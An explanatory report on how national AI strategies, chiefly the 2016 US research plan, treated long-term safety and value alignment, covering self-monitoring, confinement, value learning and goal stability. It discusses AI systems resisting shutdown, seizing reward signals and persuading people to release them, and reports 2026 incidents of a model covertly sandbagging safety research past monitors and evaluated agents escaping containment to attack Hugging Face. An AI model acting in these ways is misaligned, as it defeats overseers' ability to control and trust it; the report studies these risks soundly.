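# Long-term AI safety and value alignment in national AI strategies before 2023

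## What these documents are and what "value alignment" meant when they were written

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and the actions planned to reach them. Dozens of governments had published one by the end of 2022. Most of their pages cover research funding, skills, industry and public services. A few governments also wrote about a more distant worry, that AI far more capable than the systems of the day might pursue goals that people do not share. The two clearest cases are a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" in a US research plan of October 2016 and a sentence on "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence in the UK strategy of September 2021. To interpret these passages, readers need to know what such documents can do and what a fairly small group of researchers meant by "alignment" in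 the two years before the US plan.

### What each kind of document can do

None of these documents is a law, and none binds a company or a university. A government uses a national strategy to signal what it intends to do. It can also use the strategy to assign work to its own departments by naming an office, a task and a date. Money usually comes separately, through the budget.

A research plan has a smaller reach. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) of the National Science and Technology Council sets priorities for research funded by the US government, which came to about $1.1 billion of unclassified AI work in 2015. The Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies, acknowledged that the plan allots no money, sets no research agenda for individual agencies and makes no policy on the use of AI.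 Agencies may follow its priorities as far as their "missions, capabilities, authorities, and budgets" allow. A grant officer can therefore cite the plan as a reason to fund a topic but has no duty to fund it. Producing a plan was one of seven functions assigned to the White House subcommittee on AI that began work in May 2016, according to slides hosted by the HPC User Forum, a group for users of supercomputers.

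The United States had no full national strategy at that point. It came closer in February 2019, when President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order, which does bind federal agencies. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), from the federal computing-research programme NITRD, describes the initiative as a whole-of-government strategy.

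A legislature or government appoints the members of an advisory commission to study a question. They can write more bluntly than a ministry would, but their recommendations take effect only if someone with authority adopts them. The US National Security Commission on AI, which delivered its final report in 2021, was one such commission.

### The terms

Narrow AI, which includes every system in use in 2016, is built for particular tasks, such as translation or playing Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The US texts of 2016 call it "general AI" and describe it as a "notional future AI system". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of AGI, reprints the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

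Value alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend it to have. The first difficulty is that human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the one the programmer intended. The National Science and Technology Council called this common fault goal misspecification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dust container. The robot scores highest by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, all day. This fully satisfies the instruction, which should have specified a clean floor because that is what the owner wanted.

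Russell and colleagues also put the point formally. An engineer who verifies a system proves a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is sound, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner is an example of a wrong ψ. Another proof would not help, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

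Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued in November 2014 that the harm from a poorly specified objective could grow with the machine's ability. If the objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, a system that optimises hard will often push the remaining *n* − *k* to extreme values whenever doing so improves the objective even slightly. If people care about one of those neglected variables, the outcome may be very bad. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any task.

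One remedy he favoured was value learning, in which a system infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, instead of receiving a fixed goal. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine, he described a domestic robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind some brown beans in a noisy machine and then look happy. The robot should work out from this that coffee has value in the morning. The technique is called inverse reinforcement learning because it starts with behaviour and looks for the score that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high score.

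The Council uses "recursive self-improvement" to describe a system whose software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. Each change may make the next one easier, and some writers expect a runaway "intelligence explosion" to follow. This matters for alignment because a goal that designers checked in the first version may not survive into the tenth. Russell told Quanta that one could fairly easily prove that DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, would never change its goal of raising the score. The same kind of proof may not be possible for a program that can rewrite itself into any other program. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, and similar limits block a general proof that all possible successors behave well. Russell left open whether real systems would run into those limits.

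An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A misspecified goal leads to such an outcome only if someone builds a system powerful enough to cause harm on that scale, its goals differ from human ones in important ways, and people fail to correct or stop it in time. An official can worry about badly specified goals in hospital software without believing that any of this will happen.

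### From a book to the White House, 2014 to 2016

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book is about what happens when machines surpass people in general intelligence, and many readers know it for its example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and converts the planet into them. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking publicly warned about AI the same year.

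One unfriendly reaction came from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), in the online magazine Edge, called the idea of machines taking over a mythology with the shape of a religion. Lanier held that the real danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He argued that a cheap assassination drone is as deadly with a teenager behind it as with an algorithm, so society should deal with the drones. Russell replied in the same debate that the problem was very good decision-making applied to a slightly wrong objective, rather than machine consciousness or evil intent. He proposed that AI research change its aim from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Lanier's argument works for drones but less well for a system that acts through the internet and billions of screens, which was the case Russell had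 in mind. Within weeks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) shared the reply in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

It is uncertain who first called the problem "alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum post, traces the term to Russell's November 2014 essay. In another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls Russell suggesting the word to the institute that year, and says its drafts switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November. A second participant asked Russell in person, and he denied coining it. Either way, the term had been in public use for less than two years when US officials began drafting their plan in June 2016.

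An open letter gave the worry a respectable form. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, had organised a private conference of AI researchers, lawyers and economists. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reports in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the conference produced a set of research priorities. Russell drafted the letter in support. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), it dates from 11 January 2015 and had over 70 initial signatories. A year later it had more than 8,000. Musk, who signed it, gave money for research, and about 300 groups had applied for a share by the end of March.

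The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "alignment" or "extinction". It was mild enough that both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it. Its long list of signatures is therefore good evidence that people in the field wanted safety research, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

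The stronger material is in the attached priorities document by Russell and colleagues, which contains the vacuum cleaner example. Much of it concerns near-term questions about jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. A separate part deals with systems that might one day outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues wrote that "aligning" the values of powerful AI with our own may be difficult, because nobody can spell out human preferences across every domain. Even translating the law literally into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, was far beyond anyone's ability, and the result would have worked badly because legislators write for judges who already share their background values. Rewarding good behaviour could also fail, because a sophisticated system may learn to seize control of the reward signal. They asked for work on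 value learning, on "containers" for systems of doubtful behaviour, and on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or repair.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that this research was worth funding if the chance of successfully building such machines was merely non-negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It also quoted a panel of the main AI society, AAAI, which in 2009 had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. The insurance argument supports little more than modest spending, which made it a good fit for a research plan. The US plan quoted the paper in its chapter on ethics and cited it again in its chapter on safety.

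### Two senses of "alignment"

Those two chapters show an ambiguity in "alignment" that recurs across the official texts. In the technical sense, an aligned system has the goals that people meant it to have. In a looser sense, it conforms to ethical principles, the law and social norms. The Council used the looser sense in its chapter on ethics, where it called for AI that can "align with ethical, legal, and societal goals" and discussed fairness, transparency and moral dilemmas, but it put "value-alignment" under safety. A system can be aligned in one sense and not the other. A credit model may do what the lender wants and still discriminate unlawfully, while the vacuum cleaner violates no ethical principle but doesn't have the goal people meant it to have.

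Russell objects to this confusion in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, saying that nobody he knew in the field expected to put a single universal set of human values into a machine. But he has also used wording that encourages this misreading, writing in another essay, for Edge, that building aligned machines "turns moral philosophy into a key industry sector".

People who used "value alignment" in the technical sense still disagreed about whose goals counted. When the White House asked for public comments in 2016, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote of systems aligned with "their users' values", while AAAI wanted values aligned with both users and society. AAAI also reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. MIRI printed both comments. The term "safety" was also imprecise. *Alignment and safety part one*, by a long-standing member of the community that fears extinction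 from AI, describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make that fear respectable by using the phrase for preventing self-driving car crashes as well. This is one insider's view, but the phrase did come to cover both kinds of risk.

The meaning of value alignment was still unsettled in 2026. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that alignment is commonly described as acting in accordance with "human intentions or values", and traces misalignment either to misspecified objectives or to a gap between what the system knows and what the people relying on it know. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 research papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. A civil servant in 2016 or 2021 can hardly be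 blamed for leaving undefined a term that specialists leave undefined, but readers must therefore rely mostly on the surrounding text to work out what "alignment" means in a strategy.

### Four questions for every text

The documents differ so much in kind and length that comparing them requires the same questions each time.

1. Which risk did the writers name? The range runs from unreliable software through loss of control to human extinction, and the word "safety" fits all of it.
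2. Whose goals or values did they want AI to follow? This is the alignment target, and it may be designers, users, a nation or humanity. The choice matters, because a system that serves its user faithfully can still harm everyone else.
3. Did the government give the task an owner, money, a deadline or a duty to report? A task with no owner can lapse without anyone having failed.
4. What later action can a reader trace to the text? A research programme that starts after a strategy may have quite different causes. Better evidence would be a later document that cites the passage, a budget line for the task, or an official who explains the connection.

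## The 2016 US research plan's paragraph on long-term safety and value alignment

On page 30 of the 2016 research plan, under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", stand two sentences with fewer than a hundred words between them. In the first, the National Science and Technology Council supposes that AI systems "may eventually become capable" of recursive self-improvement, or rewriting their own software. In the second it asks for research on four things to keep such systems safe:

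- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system's behaviour stays consistent with "the original goals of human designers";
- confinement strategies, which prevent a system's release while people are still evaluating it;
- value learning, in which a system infers the "values, goals, or intentions of users";
- value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification".

Despite the word "Achieving", the Council asked only for research and named no agency, funding amount or date. The two sentences have no footnote or example and do not mention general AI, superintelligence or extinction.

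An interagency task force prepared the plan between June and October 2016. Its co-chairs were Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. The Council thanked the contributors in a single list that doesn't indicate who drafted the paragraph. The executive summary doesn't mention the paragraph. It describes Strategy 4, the chapter that contains it, as a search for systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". CRA's *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference* (2016), a newsletter article from the Computing Research Association, repeated that description for American computer scientists and said that the plan had received less press than the White House report published alongside it.

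### The rest of Strategy 4, and footnote 93

Strategy 4 opens with four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe: designers cannot test every situation a system will meet, systems that learn after deployment become hard to predict, people respond to machines in varying ways, and the programmed goals may not match the intended ones (goal misspecification). All four apply even to a warehouse robot. The National Science and Technology Council cited a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems for this list.

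The plan treats the problem at the root of value alignment first as a common engineering fault and, two pages later, as a long-term concern about systems that rewrite themselves and might lose a correct goal in the process.

The paragraph's closest equivalent to a source list is footnote 93, which cites four papers whose authors disagreed about how seriously to take superintelligence. The footnote begins "See for instance" and is attached to the sentence that introduces all of the chapter's research topics, from explainability to long-term safety. Comparing their wording is therefore the only way to link a particular paper to a particular item in the paragraph.

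Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, were the most cautious. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or switch off its own camera if its reward depends on seeing no mess. A penalty for breaking vases doesn't cover damage to electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent agents tended to lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and none of their five research problems requires a machine that rewrites itself.

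*Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), an article in Communications of the ACM by the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, is nearly as reserved. They wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what is known about how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. But they allowed that "self-design and optimization" might produce large jumps in competence, and they wanted computer scientists to study loss of control "via any pathway", even if the risk was very small and far off. Most of the article is about bugs, cyberattacks, badly worded instructions, the handover of control between people and machines, and the effects of automation on incomes.

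Only one of the four papers, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), is wholly about catastrophe. In it, Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville surveyed others' proposals for preventing AGI from causing mass death or extinction. The proposals they judged most promising included confinement for the medium term and value learning for the long term, with formal verification (mathematical proof about software) as a tool for either. Three of the Council's four items are on that shortlist. This doesn't prove that the Council took them from the survey, because the remaining paper in the footnote, on research priorities by Russell and colleagues, discusses the same three ideas.

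The mixture suited a government document because officials could cite serious computer scientists for every item without endorsing a forecast. Their sources ranged from people who expected no intelligence explosion to people who thought one might cause human extinction.

In Strategy 1, which covers long-term investment, the Council wrote that most AI researchers believed general AI was "still decades away", though there was no general consensus. The companion report gave a similar estimate. Strategy 1 also encourages research towards general-purpose AI, and the plan as a whole gives priority to subjects that industry is unlikely to fund. By that standard, the safety of machines that might exist in 2040 was a natural candidate for public funding, although the Council did not make this connection.

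### Self-monitoring

The wording of the self-monitoring item almost certainly comes from Dietterich and Horvitz. They had described "self-monitoring architectures" in which a higher-level process watches a system's actions, checks them against the designer's core intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm when something is wrong. The Council's version includes the check but not the intervention.

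Dietterich and Horvitz were thinking of driverless cars, home robots and cloud services that receive confusing inputs. They drew on runtime verification, a technique in which one program monitors another as it runs and checks each step against written rules. This works well when somebody can write the rules, such as "never open the doors while the car is moving".

Writing down what the designer wanted is much harder. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger who tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car sets off at 125 miles an hour. A monitor that held only the literal command would not detect a fault. It would also need all the unspoken conditions, such as not killing pedestrians or terrifying the passenger, and a designer who could write those down for the monitor could have written them into the car. A separate monitor still helps, because a condition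 is less likely to be missing from two independently written specifications than from one, but the designer still has to specify what they want.

A system that can change itself creates two further difficulties. The monitor is software too, so a system able to rewrite itself may also be able to rewrite the monitor. A monitor that was adequate for the first version may also not be able to interpret what the tenth version is doing. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, for a chain of monitors. People would check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system would check one slightly more capable again, and so on up to the most capable system. A single failure would break the chain, any link might misjudge the more capable system above it, and people would still have to build a trustworthy first system.

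### Confinement

Confinement means running a system in an environment that limits its contact with the outside world. Computer security researchers had studied the problem for decades because programs might leak private data. Yampolskiy adapted it to AI, with the aim of preventing a confined system from communicating without authorisation.

In Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, the central difficulty with confining an AI system is that a perfectly sealed one is useless. People want answers from it and must at least observe it, so some information has to get out and affect them. A system that understands people might use this contact to persuade them to release it. One that knew nothing about people would be safer but could do far less. Owners also have a reason to release a system, since it is worth more if it can act without waiting for permission. The writers they surveyed mostly thought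 that confinement could gain time with moderately capable systems but would fail against a mind far beyond the human level. Sotala and Yampolskiy still recommended cheap, ready-made confinement software for teams who might build something more capable than they expected, though they worried it could give those teams a false sense of security.

The Council's version is more modest than the one in this literature because it would hold systems back only "while they are being evaluated". This makes it easier to accept, but safety then depends largely on the evaluation. Good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, as Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out about systems trained by reward. The Council also did not say what result would justify release.

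### Value learning, with numbers

Research on value learning began well before 2016. Russell proposed inferring a decision-maker's aims from behaviour in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, later described an agent that assigns probabilities to a range of candidate goals and updates those probabilities as it gets evidence about people. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares called the task of building systems that learn what to value "the value learning problem".

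*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) sets out three principles from Russell. A machine's purpose must be to realise human values. It must begin uncertain about what those values are, and may never become completely certain. It must be able to learn about them by observing people's choices.

In an invented example of this learning, a navigation system starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses about a new user, that she cares about speed or that she cares about scenery. She can take a fast, dull road or a slow, scenic one. The system assumes that a person who cares about speed takes the slow road with probability 0.2, since people are sometimes careless or in an odd mood, and that a person who cares about scenery takes it with probability 0.8.

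She takes the slow road. Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the probability of that choice under the hypothesis, and then divide by the total:

P(scenery | slow road) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The next day she takes the slow road again. The system now starts from 0.80 and 0.20:

P(scenery | slow road twice) = (0.80 × 0.8) / (0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

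After two journeys, and without being told, the system has inferred what she wants with 94 per cent confidence. The remaining 6 per cent uncertainty is also useful because, unlike a system with a fixed goal, this one has a reason to ask before it plans a three-hour detour.

The figure of 0.94 depends on the assumptions behind it. If the user cares about speed but wrongly believes the scenic road is quicker, she will take it every day, and the system will count each journey as fresh evidence even though they all come from the same mistake. If the system accounted for the fact that half of all speed-minded users make this mistake, its estimate would reach 0.62 after the first journey and only 0.65 after the second. The opposite error, treating people as perfectly rational, is worse. The system then assigns zero probability to a speed-minded person taking the slow road, so if she takes it once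 by accident, the system permanently rules out the true hypothesis that she cares about speed.

Or suppose she cares about neither speed nor scenery, but avoids the fast road because it is a motorway and she is afraid of motorways. The system doesn't include this motive among its hypotheses, and because its two probabilities must add up to one, it still arrives at 0.94 for scenery. The error does no harm on her usual journey, but on holiday the system may send her along a beautiful coastal motorway. If the system had started with all three motives at equal probability, and assumed that a person afraid of motorways also takes the slow road with probability 0.8, it would have ended at 0.48 for scenery, 0.48 for fear and 0.03 for speed. Watching more of the same journeys would never distinguish scenery from fear. The system would need to see her choose between a scenic motorway and an ugly lane,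 or ask her.

| What the system assumes | Belief in "scenery" at the start | After one slow journey | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two motives, independent slips | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Half of speed-minded users wrongly think the scenic road is quicker | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| A third motive, fear of motorways | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Researchers in 2016 knew of both faults. In a consultation response that MIRI reprinted, Bostrom's institute asked how a system could infer preferences when users are "not perfectly rational". The usual repair treats odd choices as random noise around one true set of preferences, but Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that people work this way. Desires change over time, and several competing systems in the brain seem to produce them. People also have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and an observer who watches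 only the addict's purchases will learn the first desire and miss the second.

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) described a subtler problem. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it will try to manipulate the process. If the navigation system earned more reward for short journeys, it would benefit if its user preferred speed, so it might phrase its questions to encourage that answer. Armstrong found a full solution for agents that, like the navigation system, keep a probability distribution over possible goals, but thought that this design might be too restrictive for general agents.

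Amodei and colleagues considered a cooperative version where a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals, which the machine has to discover. They judged that practical systems with a rich enough model of people were still "a long way away".

### Goals that survive a rewrite

The phrase "value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification" is the most obscure in the paragraph. It most likely means that a system's values can be proven to stay the same however much the system rewrites its own code.

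There is an argument that a capable agent would keep its goals unchanged on its own. Suppose a delivery robot's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, and it now delivers 100 a day. It can rewrite itself either to plan better routes, which would raise the number to 120, or to also care about quiet streets, which would lower it to 70. The robot compares these forecasts using its current goal, so it installs the route planner and rejects the change of goal. It would have been content with 70 parcels and quiet streets after the change, but it makes the decision beforehand, when it cares only about parcels. The argument does not depend on any fear of death or attachment to self.

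The same reasoning applies when people want to make the change. Russell and colleagues noted that a system which picks the actions best suited to its task will tend to avoid being switched off, repurposed or substantially altered, whether its goal is good or bad, because each would stop it from finishing. They proposed research on corrigible systems as a remedy, but the Council's paragraph proposes nothing similar. The closest thing in Strategy 4 is a remark in the passage on trust that users should be able to regain control of a system when they want it.

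The scope of the argument is disputed. It assumes an agent that forecasts the results of its actions and scores them against a stable goal, and not every program works like that. Steve Omohundro, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, replied that a system that understood the advantages of working this way would modify itself to do so. But even some designs that pursue a goal might give up their intelligence to achieve it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a thought experiment by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which an agent is offered everything it will ever want if it first turns itself into a harmless simpleton. Several of the designs that Orseau and Ring considered seemed likely to accept.

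An agent that tries to keep its goals can still fail, because it may make a mistake each time it rewrites itself. If human values are complex and fragile, even a small change in its goals might be disastrous. Sotala and Yampolskiy outline a scheme to prevent this, in which a system must prove, before each change to itself, that the change preserves its goals and that the new version will follow the same rule. They describe two designs of this kind. In the Gödel machine, one component works on the task while a second searches for improvements. The second component may rewrite any part of the machine once it has proved that doing so serves the machine's goals. GOLEM, designed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, adopts only changes that it predicts will serve its original goal. Goertzel argued that it would stop acting rather than pursue a different goal.

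The main theoretical obstacle comes from a result by Kurt Gödel, after whom the Gödel machine is named. A system that acts only on what it can prove may have to decide whether to approve a successor that reasons by the same rules. To trust the successor in general, it must prove that whatever those rules establish is true, which includes proving that they never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The system could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Russell and colleagues cited this difficulty and did not know whether anyone could overcome it. It blocks a general guarantee for every later generation, but not more limited proofs, such as a proof that a particular update leaves the code for the goal unchanged.

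Other limits are more practical. Attackers have broken many communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs relied on assumptions that did not match how people built and used the protocols. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected proofs about AGI to be much harder than those in cryptography, since researchers would have to prove something like "this change preserves respect for human values", which nobody can write in a formal language. They thought this might be impossible, but wanted researchers to try anyway because they knew of no other way to reach high confidence that a system is safe.

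The proof item also conflicts with value learning unless designers hold the right part of the system constant, because a system whose values can never change cannot learn new ones. In the navigation example, the rule "serve whatever this user cares about" should survive every rewrite, while the 0.94 should remain open to revision. The Council did not draw this distinction, so a research team could fulfil the last item on the list by building a system that keeps the wrong values for ever.

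### Three alignment targets in one plan

The plan contains three different alignment targets. The self-monitoring item uses the goals of a system's designers, and the value-learning item uses the values, goals or intentions of users. Strategy 3, the chapter on ethics, calls for systems that align with "ethical, legal, and societal goals". The National Science and Technology Council gave no rule for choosing among these targets.

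Often no choice among the three targets is necessary. If a company designs its navigation system to serve drivers within the law, the targets agree on most journeys. They conflict if, for example, the company has promised advertisers that cars will pass their restaurants, the driver wants a scenic route, and the most scenic lane runs past a village school that doesn't want the traffic. A monitor that checks for the designers' original goals would report a fault if the system obeyed the driver, and a system that had learned the driver's wishes perfectly would fill the lane with cars despite the school's objection.

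Strategy 3 does discuss conflicts of value. The Council acknowledged that ethics varies with "culture, religion, and beliefs" and asked for methods by which AI could resolve conflicts where strict rules are impracticable. It also mentioned a two-tier design in which a monitoring agent assesses whether the main system's actions are ethical and legal. The self-monitoring architecture in Strategy 4 is much the same, except that it checks the system against its designers' goals. A laboratory that built such a monitor would have to choose between the two standards.

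The choice of users is narrower than it may look, because Russell's principles refer to human values, which people who never use a system also have. The plan's vision of the future is one in which AI benefits all members of society, but the safety paragraph does not make humanity as a whole a target. Specialists were no more consistent at the time. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from MIRI, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to align a system with "the interests of the operators" and a few lines later measured success by the designer's intentions.

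### The premise and the four research lines in 2026

The paragraph's premise was a remote possibility in 2016, but by the autumn of 2026 part of it described ordinary working practice at a leading AI company. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing covered by Infobae (October 2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

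The models have also become good at deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task.

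The figure for code comes close to meeting the Council's definition, "substantial software modifications" by software "rather than by human programmers". Two differences matter for safety. Claude works under human supervision, so people can still reject a change. Also, a model that helps to build its successor is not editing its own goals in place, as the delivery robot does, because the successor gets its goals from a new round of training, which the company controls. Both differences depend on people understanding what they approve, which becomes harder as the volume of AI-written code grows. The forecast in Strategy 1 does not apply here, since the plan described general AI as "decades away" and never said that self-improvement had to wait for it.

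Separate AI systems now routinely monitor what a model writes and does. As one would expect of a check on behaviour, this monitoring can miss underperformance that a model does not disclose. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent in matched tasks presented as capabilities work. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

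Confinement during evaluation, which the 2016 plan mentioned, has since become an operational problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI (November 2026) said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

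The labour of proving things has unexpectedly become a much smaller obstacle. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified a machine-checkable proof of 17 million lines, which a mathematician at Anthropic had found with Claude. But mathematicians had an exact statement of the hypothesis to work from, and there is no such statement for "this model still has the goals its designers intended". OpenAI's current method for that claim is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence.

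Value learning has the clearest continuous line of research from 2016 to the present. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes that a system first learn what to achieve from a user's feedback and then learn how to achieve it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses a difficulty that the navigation example leaves out. Even a system that interprets every choice correctly will face outcomes that people care about but never have occasion to choose between. The paper proposes using the rational links between values. Someone who wants one thing as a means to another will usually stop wanting the first when it no longer leads to the second, so a system that has learned the link can predict choices it has never seen.

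*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes Soares's value learning problem as a starting point, but criticises the methods that grew out of this work, including learning rewards from human feedback. These methods produce a score for behaviour that people approve of, but the score is generally not tied to any particular human value or ethical principle. If a system trained this way always takes the scenic road, even its designers may be unable to tell whether it has learned to seek scenery or to avoid motorways.

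## The 2016 White House report and the public consultation behind both documents

The White House released the research plan in October 2016 together with a broader report on AI policy, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the plan, the Council asked for research on long-term safety but did not say how worried the government was about it. In the report, the Council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". Officials wrote both documents after a public consultation that ran from May to July.

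### Five workshops and 161 responses

Ed Felten, a deputy chief technology officer at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), announced the consultation on 3 May 2016. According to FedScoop, a news site about government technology, the announcement came after public talk of an "apocalyptic threat" from learning machines. Felten's blog post, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, whose title the Council later reused, was calmer. He listed jobs, safety and regulation among the policy challenges and noted that AI systems can "behave in surprising ways".

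*White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (Darrow, 2016) reported plans for four workshops. OSTP held five, most of them co-hosted by a university. They covered law and governance (Seattle), social good (Washington), emerging topics (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended in person.

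Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop on 28 June, and several other speakers referred to the paper. The Council later copied its list of five problems into the report, including how a cleaning robot can experiment with mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The robot may detect dirt better than any person and still not know to avoid the outlet. The Council described the difficulty as giving machines common sense, and thought researchers were making slow progress on it.

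Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that because nobody can see clearly how these algorithms reach their results, the best protection available is to list many bad outcomes and build a specialised test for each. The National Science and Technology Council illustrated the need for such tests with a photo-captioning program that labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although tests had shown that it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos. A specific test of how the program labelled faces could have caught this. However, Moore's method finds only the failures that somebody has thought to list.

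The workshop's other theme was that AI practitioners should learn from the people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. Engineering fields tend to start as a craft, become a trade with rules of thumb, and mature into a profession with established theory. AI practice in 2016 was still partly a craft. In Recommendation 19, the Council called for "a mature field of AI safety engineering", but addressed this to AI and safety professionals and their societies, and gave no agency a role.

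The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) also invited written comments from the public. The request closed on 22 July with 161 responses, which Felten and Lyons (2016) released on 6 September. The first few in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) show the range. A truck driver warned that automation would destroy his job. Another respondent wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A third, with *Terminator* in mind, feared a self-aware machine that understood people could turn it off and did not want them to. Russell and his colleagues had already reached much the same conclusion about shutdown, but their argument did not rely on self-awareness.

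### What the experts and lobbyists argued

The best-known comments on long-term safety are those MIRI reprinted. MIRI chose them because they dealt with its own subject, so they are a guide to the arguments officials received, but not to how many respondents held each view.

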